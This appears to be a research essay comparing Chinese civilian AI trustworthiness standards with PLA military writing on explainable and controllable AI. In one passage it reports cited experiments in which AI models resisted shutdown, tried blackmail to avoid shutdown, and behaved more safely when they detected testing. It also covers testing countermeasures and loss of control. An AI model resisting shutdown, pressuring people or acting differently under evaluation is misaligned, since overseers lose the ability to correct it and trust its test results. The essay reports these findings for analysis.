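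MacroPolo's *Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (2021) points out that the five characteristics match a list from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and are close to the OECD's. The white paper also reviews dozens of foreign initiatives. Its analyst at MacroPolo, Matt Sheehan, takes this as evidence that foreign debates reach Chinese policymakers. This is good evidence of where the headings came from, but weaker evidence of how Chinese companies and officials apply them, since two governments can agree on "transparency" and still disagree about what citizens may know.

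Sheehan was more interested in CAICT's plans for testing. In April 2021, three months before the white paper, CAICT had invited companies to submit their products to its first "Trustworthy AI Evaluation". He expected the early tests to be crude because the concepts were hard to define.

CAICT and JD Explore Academy also advised the government to draft more laws on trustworthy AI, develop commercial insurance for it, and be cautious about research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could handle most intellectual work. The insurance advice is the most original of the three. If an insurer expects one product in 1,000 to cause a loss of 1 million yuan, it needs to collect at least 1,000 yuan for each. If the true rate is one in 100, it will pay out ten times what it collected, so it has a strong reason to demand good tests. But new AI products have short records, which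 makes their failure rates hard to estimate, and insurance pays only after the damage has happened.

### What CAICT has changed since

CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022) described trustworthiness as one of three "dimensions" of AI's development, alongside innovation and engineering. It treated responsible and trustworthy AI as a matter of consensus and discussed how to apply it at every stage of a system's life.

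Large language models then widened the subject. In December 2023 CAICT and SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, published *大模型可信赖研究报告* ("Research report on the trustworthiness of large models"). It uses 可信赖 for "trustworthy" and lists bias and infringement of rights as risks, as well as security holes and attacks. Ant, Alibaba and Baidu, which build such models, were among its main contributors.

A year later, CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) ("AI risk governance report") builds on the five characteristics of 2021, replacing "data protection" with "privacy protection". An earlier page of the same report lists the core principles differently, as safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. The report's main addition is a repeating cycle in which a company identifies, assesses and responds to risks.

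The cycle starts from CAICT's position that eliminating every risk is technically impossible and not worth attempting, in contrast to the "zero tolerance of error" in Zeng and Zheng's article. A company should estimate how severe and how likely each danger is, decide how much risk is acceptable, and compare the two. A risk has high priority if its severity is far above the acceptable level, and low priority if it is far below. The company can then delay or cancel the system, reduce the risk, insure against it, or accept it and keep monitoring it. Afterwards, it measures the remaining risk before deciding whether the system is ready for use.

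This is more useful to an engineer than a list of virtues, but much depends on how the company calculates risk. CAICT suggests attaching a potential loss to each risk. A fault that costs 1,000 yuan and happens 10,000 times a year has an expected cost of 10 million yuan a year. So does a disaster that costs 1 billion yuan and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. A company could compensate the fault's victims out of its normal income, while the disaster might destroy the company and much of a town. CAICT partly allows for this difference by recommending insurance only for risks that could cause a large financial loss but have little effect on society.

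The 2024 report also links explainability to responsibility. When AI causes harm and even specialists can't reconstruct how it reached its answer, it is hard to decide who is at fault. CAICT is concerned with explaining the AI's answer to people who argue about the damage later, rather than to an officer making decisions during a battle.

By January 2026 the tone had changed. In *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) ("Research report on AI safety governance"), CAICT writes that AI models are becoming more of a black box and gives three reasons for concern. Errors and malicious material in the training data pass into the model in hidden form, engineers can't trace a bad answer back through hundreds of billions of weights, and users can't judge whether an answer is reliable. CAICT's own tests found false statements in more than 10 per cent of the output of language models, and in more than 30 per cent for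 models that also handle images and other media.

The report also treats control differently than its predecessors did. The 2021 framework treated control as something a designer could build into a product by letting a person take over, whereas CAICT now discusses models that resist human control. It cites experiments by the research group Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, despite instructions to allow it. It also cites a test scenario in which Claude Opus 4, a model from the American company Anthropic, tried in 84 per cent of runs to blackmail people into not shutting it down. The report also mentions research showing that some models behave more safely when they detect that they are being tested.

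These results come from situations that researchers built to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. The last finding matters more for the rest of the CAICT programme, because its evaluations, like the military's four checks, rely on a system behaving the same way in service as in a test. If a model can distinguish a test from real use, passing is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in service.

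CAICT lists several possible answers. Testers can disguise a test as real work, or confuse the model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use. They can also monitor the model's written reasoning as well as its output, though Google's Gemini experiment shows how training can make that reasoning less informative. CAICT concedes, more frankly than most PLA Daily authors, that its understanding of AI safety is limited to present technology and to dangers that have already appeared.

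### Who writes the standards

Unlike white papers, which are advisory, standards give engineers an agreed text to work from. Three Chinese committees write most of the relevant standards. TC28, the national committee for information technology, has an AI subcommittee. TC260 covers cybersecurity. MIIT/TC1, the newest, belongs to the industry ministry. In July 2025, MIIT/TC1 issued a guide to the AI safety standards that the ministry's industries will need.

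The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) compiled the *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) with guidance from the TC28 subcommittee and a national working group set up in 2018. The contributors include Huawei, Tencent and SenseTime, universities, CAICT, and the Chinese branches of IBM and Microsoft. CESI and CAICT answer to the same ministry, so one ministry oversees the publishers of the main white papers and the institute that supports TC28's work on AI, and it also has a committee of its own.

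Companies take a large part in writing the rules for their own products. *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*, from SESEC, a project that keeps a European standards expert in China, describes a group led by a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with three deputies from companies, including SenseTime. The group has produced standards for assessing deep-learning algorithms and for testing the quality of machine-learning systems. Company engineers know best what a test can measure, but they also have an interest in tests that their products will pass. A reader of the finished standard can't tell whether expertise or self-interest decided a given clause.

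CESI's paper and the white paper on AI safety standards that TC260 issued in 2019 are now mainly of historical interest. Both predate ChatGPT, and the typical AI product in CESI's paper recognises images or speech. CESI's wording is still instructive. The paper uses "intelligentization" (智能化) for making products and services smarter, with no military meaning. It also calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable" development of data and AI so that criminals can't abuse them. "Controllable" here is about the people who use AI, so a program that perfectly obeyed a fraudster would not count as controllable.

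The state has pushed the committees to work faster. A 2024 national guide, translated by CSET, set a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI by 2026. CAICT is leading work on one of the industry standards, which covers how well an organization manages the risks of its AI systems. It would turn part of CAICT's own risk cycle into a standard.

In the newspaper article *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, Yao (2026) reports that the industry ministry and nine other departments have issued a pilot guideline for the ethics review of AI technology. The article presents the guideline as a framework for trustworthy AI, although an ethics review is used to decide whether a project should go ahead at all. A product could therefore pass every robustness test and still fail the review.

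### What a recommended standard obliges anyone to do

The code of a Chinese national standard shows whether it is compulsory. GB stands for "national standard" (国标), and an added T (推) marks it as recommended. Under the Standardization Law, as revised in 2017, everyone concerned must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. Some AI standards are mandatory, such as GB 45438-2025, which specifies how companies must label AI-generated text, pictures and sound. The main terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, is a recommended standard.

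A recommended standard can still become binding in practice. A regulation may refer to it, a buyer may write it into a contract, or a company may publicly declare that its product meets it, which legally binds the company to that claim. Suppose a hospital's contract requires a diagnostic program to be explainable as the national terminology standard defines the word. If the program displays only a score, the hospital can sue the supplier on the basis of that definition. But it can't argue that the explanations are too few or too vague, because the standard only defines terms and doesn't set a minimum level of explanation.

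Other texts are weaker still, such as the May 2026 practice guideline described in SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*. It collects existing legal duties and common industry practice, mainly to help small and medium-sized companies, and creates no new rules.

These civilian definitions do not apply directly to weapons, because the Standardization Law leaves military standards to separate rules from the government and the Central Military Commission. If the military wanted its suppliers to follow a civilian definition, it would have to write that definition into its own standards or contracts.

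### The four words in the standards

GB/T 41867-2022 appeared on 12 October 2022 and took effect on 1 May 2023, according to a glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (Tsinghua CISS). A commercial catalogue, *GB/T 41867-2022 English PDF*, still listed it as valid in October 2025. Cheng and Peng wrote in 2023 that the standard introduced some concepts from AI ethics and that China had no other standard on trustworthy AI. They found the existing guides too general to amount to a system and thought that naming robustness and explainability wasn't enough without technical standards for achieving them. TC260 has since filled part of the gap with GB/T 45654-2025, which sets basic security requirements for generative AI services.

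The standard's vocabulary can mislead when applied to weapons. For example, the standard defines an AI cluster (人工智能集群) as a set of AI computing units under unified control, such as a group of servers, but soldiers use the same word, 集群, for a swarm of drones. The Tsinghua glossary places this definition under "swarm intelligence", next to a textbook's account of many simple individuals acting together. Unified control fits servers, but many swarm designers are trying to do without it.

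The natural comparison for the Chinese standard is ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which came out three months earlier. The table paraphrases its definitions and sets them beside the nearest ones on CAICT's slides.

| Word | ISO/IEC | Wang Yuntao |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The system can meet the expectations of those with a stake in it, and others can verify this | No single definition, but five characteristics |
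| Explainability | The system can express the important factors behind its results so that people understand them | People can understand the system's decisions |
| Controllability | A human or another outside agent can intervene in the system's functioning | No definition, but a design that lets people take over |
| Robustness | The system keeps up its level of performance under any circumstances | It resists malicious attacks (under the name "stability") |

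The strength of the international definition of trustworthiness is that it requires verification. Under it, a recogniser that works perfectly but that nobody has been able to test isn't yet trustworthy, and a careful officer should take the same view. The definition's weakness is that the result depends on whose expectations count. The stakeholders in a loan program are the bank, its customers and the regulator. For an armed drone, they might include the commander, the crew, nearby friendly troops and the civilians below, and these people expect different things. A poor system could also meet the definition if everybody expected little of it.

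Under ISO/IEC 22989, an explanation answers the question "why?", and a note to the definition adds that it needn't show that the decision was the best one. A list of Shapley credits would therefore meet the definition, even for a network that had mistaken an airliner for a bomber. Wang Yuntao's definition is shorter but more demanding, because to understand a decision, a person may need to know how the factors combined and perhaps why the system didn't choose the alternatives. Cheng and Peng take a middle course. They argue that a supplier needn't disclose every calculation, since people explain one another's behaviour without tracing nerve signals. The supplier should describe what the algorithm does, where it fails, the rules and steps by which it decides, and any unusual risks. A careful manufacturer could put all of that in a manual, but the manual wouldn't help with a particular decision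 that the rules fail to explain, and deep networks make many such decisions.

ISO/IEC 22989 defines controllability in terms of an outside agent being able to intervene, but that agent doesn't have to be a person. A drone that only another program could stop would be controllable under the standard, yet out of human control in the usual military sense. The broad wording is reasonable for a factory, where an automatic cut-out may react faster than any worker. A military author who borrowed it without adding "human" would leave out human control, the main point of requiring controllability.

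Robustness "under any circumstances" is an impossible standard, as zero error is for accuracy. No camera, for example, performs as well in the dark as in daylight. A tester can make the definition usable by specifying the circumstances, such as rain, smoke and three kinds of jamming, and how much loss of performance is acceptable. Wang Yuntao's narrower definition is easier to test, but it leaves out bad weather and worn parts, which probably cause more civilian failures than attackers do.

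### Loss of control in the safety framework

TC260 has also written a more ambitious document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which is neither a law nor a standard. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, a Chinese diplomatic proposal, and Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the first version divided risks into those inherent in AI and those that arise from its application. The second adds "derivative" risks to society at large, such as lost jobs and energy demand. CAICT also writes of derivative (衍生) problems but includes ordinary misuse, such as fraud with faked videos, so a company that follows both texts has to distinguish between two meanings of the word.

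Framework 2.0 grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, by three criteria: the setting in which people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. If the scores were simply added up, a program that recommends films to 100 million people, which scores high on scale, might get the same grade as one that controls the valves of a single chemical plant, which scores high on setting. TC260 has begun work on a national standard for classifying and grading AI applications, and the framework's practical effect will depend largely on how that standard combines the three criteria.

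The second version also adds a principle that links trustworthy application with preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory calls the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He says that the core aim has moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. His commentary appeared on the website of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, so he was unlikely to play down the change. Still, the principle makes loss of control a central concern of a national document on AI safety, whereas Xi had only called for AI to be controllable in 2018.

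The principle doesn't supply a method, and settling what counts as human control of a system with millions of users would take much more work. The phrase also covers two dangers that need different remedies. In the shutdown experiments that CAICT cites, a model doesn't follow people's instructions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, points to a passage in Framework 2.0 about losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Extremists and terrorists could obtain that knowledge from a model that follows their instructions exactly, so making models more obedient would help with the first danger but worsen the second.

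Developers try to build models that accept correction from the people responsible for them but refuse some requests from everybody else. They can keep a model this way as long as it runs on their own computers. Once they publish the weights, a user with modest skills can retrain the model to stop refusing.

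## What passes between civilian and military work

Military and civilian authors in China ask for many of the same qualities in AI. The table compares what articles in PLA Daily demanded in 2026 with what civilian principles, white papers and frameworks have asked for since 2019.

| Quality | PLA Daily authors | Civilian texts | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | "High reliability" | "Reliable and controllable" systems | Both |
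| Explainability | Clear decision logic | Explanations of purpose, functions and algorithms | Both |
| Traceability | Reasoning that people can trace and check | Logs and audits | Both |
| Human control | Safety valves, commanders with final authority | A design that lets a person take over | Both |
| Responsibility | Duties divided in advance | Clear duties, compensation for victims | Both |
| Resistance to interference | Strong resistance | Gradual improvement | Both |
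| Resistance to deception | Training on adversarial samples | Protection against attacks | Both |
| Zero tolerance of error | Demanded by Zeng and Zheng | Impossible, according to CAICT | Military only |
| Privacy | Not among the demands | A main characteristic | Civilian only |
| Fairness | Not among the demands | A main characteristic | Civilian only |

Civilian systems also need to resist deception, as the researchers who unlocked phones with patterned glasses showed. A weapon differs mainly in who is trying to deceive it, since an army can spend far more on decoys than a thief can on glasses. Of the demands discussed here, only zero tolerance of error has no civilian counterpart, and it comes from a single article.

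Privacy and fairness are understandably missing from the military side. Armies photograph enemy tanks without consent, for example. But fairness does have a military use. If developers train a recogniser mostly on trucks from one province, it may mistake farmers' trucks in another province for army vehicles, and the farmers there will suffer more of its errors. Zeng and Zheng's tests in varied terrain might expose this fault, though it would be classed as poor adaptation.

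### How much shared words can prove

Civilian work could have left three kinds of trace in military writing: shared words, citations of civilian documents, and civilian definitions formally adopted in military standards or contracts. Shared words are the weakest evidence of influence, because people who work on the same technology often need the same words anyway.

An unusual phrase shared by two documents is stronger evidence of borrowing than a common word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst thinks it equally likely that a military author did or didn't draw on a civilian white paper. If "reliable" would appear in 95 per cent of independent lists of this kind and in all the borrowed ones, finding it raises the probability of borrowing only from 50 to 51 per cent. If an odd phrase would appear in 2 per cent of independent lists and 40 per cent of borrowed ones, finding it raises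 the probability from 50 to 95 per cent. Textual scholars use the same reasoning when they trace manuscripts through copying mistakes.

The shared words in the table are too common to be strong evidence that Zeng and Zheng worked from CAICT's five characteristics. The missing words are only weak evidence that they didn't. If they had used that list, they might have kept privacy or fairness, but they could also have dropped both as irrelevant to a battlefield.

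### Two vocabularies in one glossary

Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) is a glossary for an unofficial dialogue between Chinese and American security experts. Its 14 authors include two scholars from the National University of Defense Technology and two who had held posts at the National Defense University. The glossary cites the PLA's 2011 dictionary of military terms for weapons and equipment. Its sources for explainability are the national terminology standard GB/T 41867-2022, the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 and CAICT's 2021 white paper.

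The glossary's English version accurately reproduces the international standard's note that an explanation needn't show that the decision was the best one. The Chinese version instead says that explainability doesn't try to give reasons for "achieving the necessary superior characteristics" (实现必要的优越特性), which makes sense only as a poor translation of that note. The definition therefore almost certainly passed from the international standard into Chinese, and from there into a text about weapons.

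The group's definition of trustworthy AI also brings privacy, fairness and predictability, which Zeng and Zheng leave out, into a discussion of national security.

Civilian and military vocabulary mix most in the entry on controllability. The group defines it as people's ability to guide, supervise, assess, interrupt and stop an AI system, with people bearing final responsibility. The group cites a civilian guide to AI ethics standards and two position papers from China's foreign ministry, one from 2021 on military AI and one from 2022 on AI ethics. The ministry wrote about both fields, so diplomats may have spread terms between them as much as engineers did.

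Diplomats had applied the whole set of words to weapons by 2022. The glossary quotes a Chinese working paper from that year, which divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Acceptable weapons always stay under human control, and soldiers can use them in a safe, trustworthy, reliable and controllable way (安全、可信、可靠、可控). The glossary's English version translates 可信 as "credibly", which hides the link with trustworthy AI. It also translates a person's ability to halt the weapon at any time as the vaguer ability to intervene.

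Under the definition, a weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, acts without human control throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills regardless of circumstances, and learns in ways that exceed human prediction. Kong and colleagues' agents, which improve their own algorithms in combat, could have the last feature. But a lethal agent that evolves in this way would still fall outside the definition if it had a working off switch.

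The glossary is good evidence that military scholars know the civilian definitions and are willing to endorse them publicly. It is weaker evidence about weapons design, because the authors chose their words for a conversation with Americans, and a scholar who accepts a definition there may not use it when advising engineers.

Newspaper articles have no footnotes, so they borrow more vaguely. In a September 2026 PLA Daily article on AI in command and uncrewed combat, Xie Siqiang of the Academy of Military Science warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgements and that autonomous systems out of control could escalate a conflict. Xie applies a general document, the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, to military AI and presents it as a practical guide, but takes from it only a broad direction ("safe and controllable") and no definition that an engineer could test.

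### Committees and shared standards

Defence institutes also help to write civilian texts. The 57 contributing institutions listed in CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) include the Beijing Aerospace Automatic Control Research Institute, which belongs to China's main state rocket maker, and an institute of CETC, the state defence electronics group. These institutes may have used the civilian definitions in their own work, brought military needs to the civilian text, or only commented on a chapter. CESI would be well placed to connect civilian and military work, because its parent ministry also oversees the agency in charge of the defence industry. But the white paper describes only CESI's civilian work.

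A newer standard provides firmer evidence. In November 2025 the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a learned society, issued *复杂智能系统测试性技术要求* (2025) ("Technical requirements for testability of complex intelligent systems"). Its drafters included people from Beihang University and from institutes of the shipbuilding, ordnance, electronics and aviation industries. It is a voluntary standard for complex intelligent systems in general, not a military one.

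These drafters borrowed openly from civilian work. They refer to national standards for software quality, personal information and large AI models. They define privacy as a person's authority over health-related information, citing a civilian standard for health-monitoring devices. That definition is far too narrow for a general standard on intelligent systems, and the mismatch would suggest borrowing even if the drafters had not named their source.

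They use "controllability" (可控性) in yet another sense, to mean a tester's ability to set the inputs, parameters, environment and random numbers of a test, and so to repeat it. By this definition, a drone could be fully controllable in the laboratory even if nobody could stop it in flight.

The standard turns some vague demands into numbers. To measure how reproducible a system's explanations are, testers enter the same input many times and calculate how often the explanation stays the same. This would expose a method that gives a different reason each time, but a heat map that highlighted the same wrong area every time would still score 100 per cent.

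The overall grade has a similar weakness. Testers score nine qualities from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average, and a system needs about 0.9 to get an A. One of the nine is coverage, which includes the share of planned attacks that testers tried. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 on the other eight qualities and 0.2 on coverage averages 0.91 and gets an A. If experts gave coverage 30 per cent of the weight, the same system would score 0.76 and get a C. Experts set the weights separately for each kind of system, so a buyer would need to know the weights as well as the grade.

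The document names no military buyer that requires the standard, and some defence engineers would prefer separate rules. Xu Chenhua (2020), of CETC's standards research centre, proposed a framework of standards for intelligent weapons in *智能化武器装备标准体系框架研究* ("Research on the standard system framework of intelligent weaponry"). Xu argues that these weapons differ markedly from civilian AI products because they are meant to become a "main actor of war" (战争主体), working closely with people who no longer operate them directly.

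The military could write separate rules and still use civilian definitions of common terms, possibly through military software standards. Terms and methods can also pass from military researchers to civilians, as Shen Changxiang's work on trusted computing suggests.

### What the PLA asks suppliers for

Contracts would be better evidence than articles, because a supplier has to meet their terms. The largest published study of what the PLA asks for is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026). The researchers used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The model translated the requests into English, and the researchers then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

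Many of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying out prototypes. They cover systems for predicting political events, recognising ships, tracking satellites and making fake videos. Several specify qualities similar to those Zeng and Zheng demanded in 2026.

| Zeng and Zheng's requirement | Closest request that Probasco and colleagues describe |
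|---|---|
| High reliability | Communications with "high reliability" for a shared tactical network |
| Resistance to deception | Face recognition that resists spoofing |
| Resistance to interference | Algorithms that counter enemy jamming |
| Zero tolerance of error | Cameras with an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million |
| Explainability | None |

The camera request is a more sensible version of zero tolerance, because it gives testers a number to check. The requests closest to explainability are for diagrams of network traffic that would help operators notice anomalies and make better decisions. These diagrams would show the data, but they wouldn't necessarily explain why an AI system classified something as an attack.

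The study doesn't establish whether the PLA asks for explainable or trustworthy AI. Probasco and colleagues weren't looking for those words, and they chose not to count requests by technique or task. They largely left robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies, although human control matters most for such machines. They had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons. The PLA's contracts could therefore commonly require explanations without this appearing in the study.

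Anyone with access to the collection could quickly settle part of the question by searching the Chinese texts for 可解释 and 可信, and for 可控 outside the phrase 自主可控. Outsiders can't, because the requests are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

The PLA appears to aim many of these requests at commercial companies that haven't worked for it before. If the PLA didn't define "explainable" in a request, such a company would probably use the civilian definition it already knew. Civilian definitions could then enter military systems without any official decision. Something similar could happen when the PLA buys finished products. In some requests, it asks for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which developed them under civilian rules.

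Some requests also conflict with the demands in PLA Daily. The PLA has sought chips designed by the American companies NVIDIA and AMD, although Kong and colleagues want chip design to be free of foreign control. Privacy is absent from the military list, and one request is for a tool that would intrude on it by recovering cloud data from apps that a phone's owner has removed.

### A common American source

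Chinese officers and civilians could also have learned the same terms from Americans. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding a programme on explainable AI in 2017, two years before China issued its governance principles. The programme aimed to help people, including soldiers, understand AI systems well enough to know when to trust them.

Chinese engineers use American methods. Liu, Yang and Huang's missile-defence system relies on Grad-CAM and LIME, which researchers at American universities developed, and the 2025 testability standard lists LIME and a Shapley method among its abbreviations. This is good evidence of a shared research literature but weak evidence of DARPA's influence. LIME appeared in 2016, before funding for DARPA's programme began, and Chinese engineers could have learned about it without knowing of DARPA's interest in the subject.

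The other candidate is a set of ethical principles for military AI that the Defense Innovation Board (2019), which advises the Pentagon, proposed in October 2019. The board wanted AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In the Chinese translation that CSET commissioned, the last three became 可追溯, 可靠 and 可控, all of which are common in Chinese military writing.

Part of this match comes from the translator, who could have chosen another word for "governable". Xi Jinping had also used 可靠 and 可控 together a year earlier, so Chinese writers didn't need to take them from the board. The Chinese officers' list also omits the American fairness principle, which they might have included if they had worked from the American list. The board explicitly applied that principle to combat systems, asking the Pentagon to avoid unintended bias that could harm people. Zeng and Zheng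 demand explainability, which isn't one of the board's five principles, though the board recommended research that would help with the black-box problem.

The definitions also differ. The board's "traceable" AI requires experts to properly understand the technology and how developers built it, with methods that others can audit. The Tsinghua group's traceability means recording the data, processing and output at each stage so that people can follow a decision afterwards. If an army kept perfect logs of a network its engineers barely understood, it would nearly meet the Chinese definition but fail the American one.

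Brookings (2024) published the American half of the dialogue's glossary, which draws largely on US government texts. Its definition requires an explanation to reflect the process that produced the output, for example by including alternatives the system considered and rejected. Under the Tsinghua definition, a system reveals its reasoning clearly enough for people to understand and trust its conclusions. In the American glossary, a user's trust is a separate psychological matter that nobody can yet measure. The American definition is safer for a weapon, because a false but persuasive explanation can also produce trust.

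The two teams wrote parallel glossaries so that each would know exactly what the other meant by its terms. A common American source could explain why Chinese authors discuss explainability, but it explains much less about what they mean by it.

### Xi's "trustworthy tool" in the army's newspaper

Leaders' language may be another common source, since civilian officials and military officers both study Xi's speeches. On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI should become humanity's "trustworthy tool" (可信工具). He used the phrase in the second of his four points, where he also called for keeping AI under human control. Later he repeated his older formula that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控), and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

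The official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), has "a trusted tool for humanity". This is a weaker demand, because "trusted" doesn't mean "trustworthy". The English text also translates the older formula as "safe, secure and controllable". This omits reliability, which Xinhua's Chinese text names, perhaps because the translator used two words for 安全 and none for 可靠.

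The next table follows the speech's phrases through three later articles on the army's news site.

| Text | "Trustworthy tool" | Safe, reliable, controllable | Under human control | Discusses military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, 17 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Xinhua commentary, 19 July | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PLA Daily theory article, 29 July | No | Yes | No | No |
| Xie's PLA Daily article, 15 September | No | Only "safe and controllable" | Yes, in similar words | Yes |

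The new phrase appeared on the army's site within two days, in a commentary by four Xinhua reporters. They explain that "trustworthy" means making sure AI is safe, reliable and controllable. On this reading, the word adds nothing to the older formula, and it doesn't require a system to be explainable. Their examples of risk are civilian, such as biased algorithms and the misuse of personal data.

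In their PLA Daily theory article of 29 July, Wen Lihao and Yang Aihua develop the image of the horse but leave out the "trustworthy tool". They call for a dedicated AI law, better safety technology and international cooperation. They discuss data poisoning and faked videos, and they want China to have its own complete supply of AI safety technology, but they don't mention weapons. Other PLA Daily authors may have used Xi's new phrase, but these two articles keep more of the older wording.

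Official stock phrases also appear in military writing, though. Wen and Yang describe the Global AI Governance Initiative with a long string of phrases about AI for good, safety, control and fairness, and call it a systematic, practical and workable guide. Seven weeks later, Xie's article on military AI used almost the same string. So much identical wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so Xie either followed the earlier article or used the same official text.

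Some authors openly extend Xi's remarks to subjects he wasn't discussing. In *强军利器的人工智能技术* ("AI technology as a powerful weapon for strengthening the army"), Sun Bolin (2026), an adviser to the Chinese Association of Automation, quotes Xi on AI and manufacturing, then asserts that the instruction applies equally to the military field. By the same reasoning, an author could treat a sentence about humanity's tools as guidance for weapons.

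Leaders' language can't explain the whole military list. Zeng and Zheng published their five requirements in June, a month before the speech. They could have taken reliability from Xi's 2018 formula, but neither that formula nor the speech includes explainability or resistance to deception. Military engineers had practical reasons to demand both, and could draw on a large research literature about them.

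Some of Xi's wording may also have come from civilian specialists. In the speech he warns of "inherent and derivative" risks (内生和衍生风险), a distinction that TC260's safety framework had drawn ten months earlier. His speechwriters may have taken it from that framework or from the experts behind it. A PLA author who quotes Xi on these risks may be repeating a civilian committee's idea without having read its framework.
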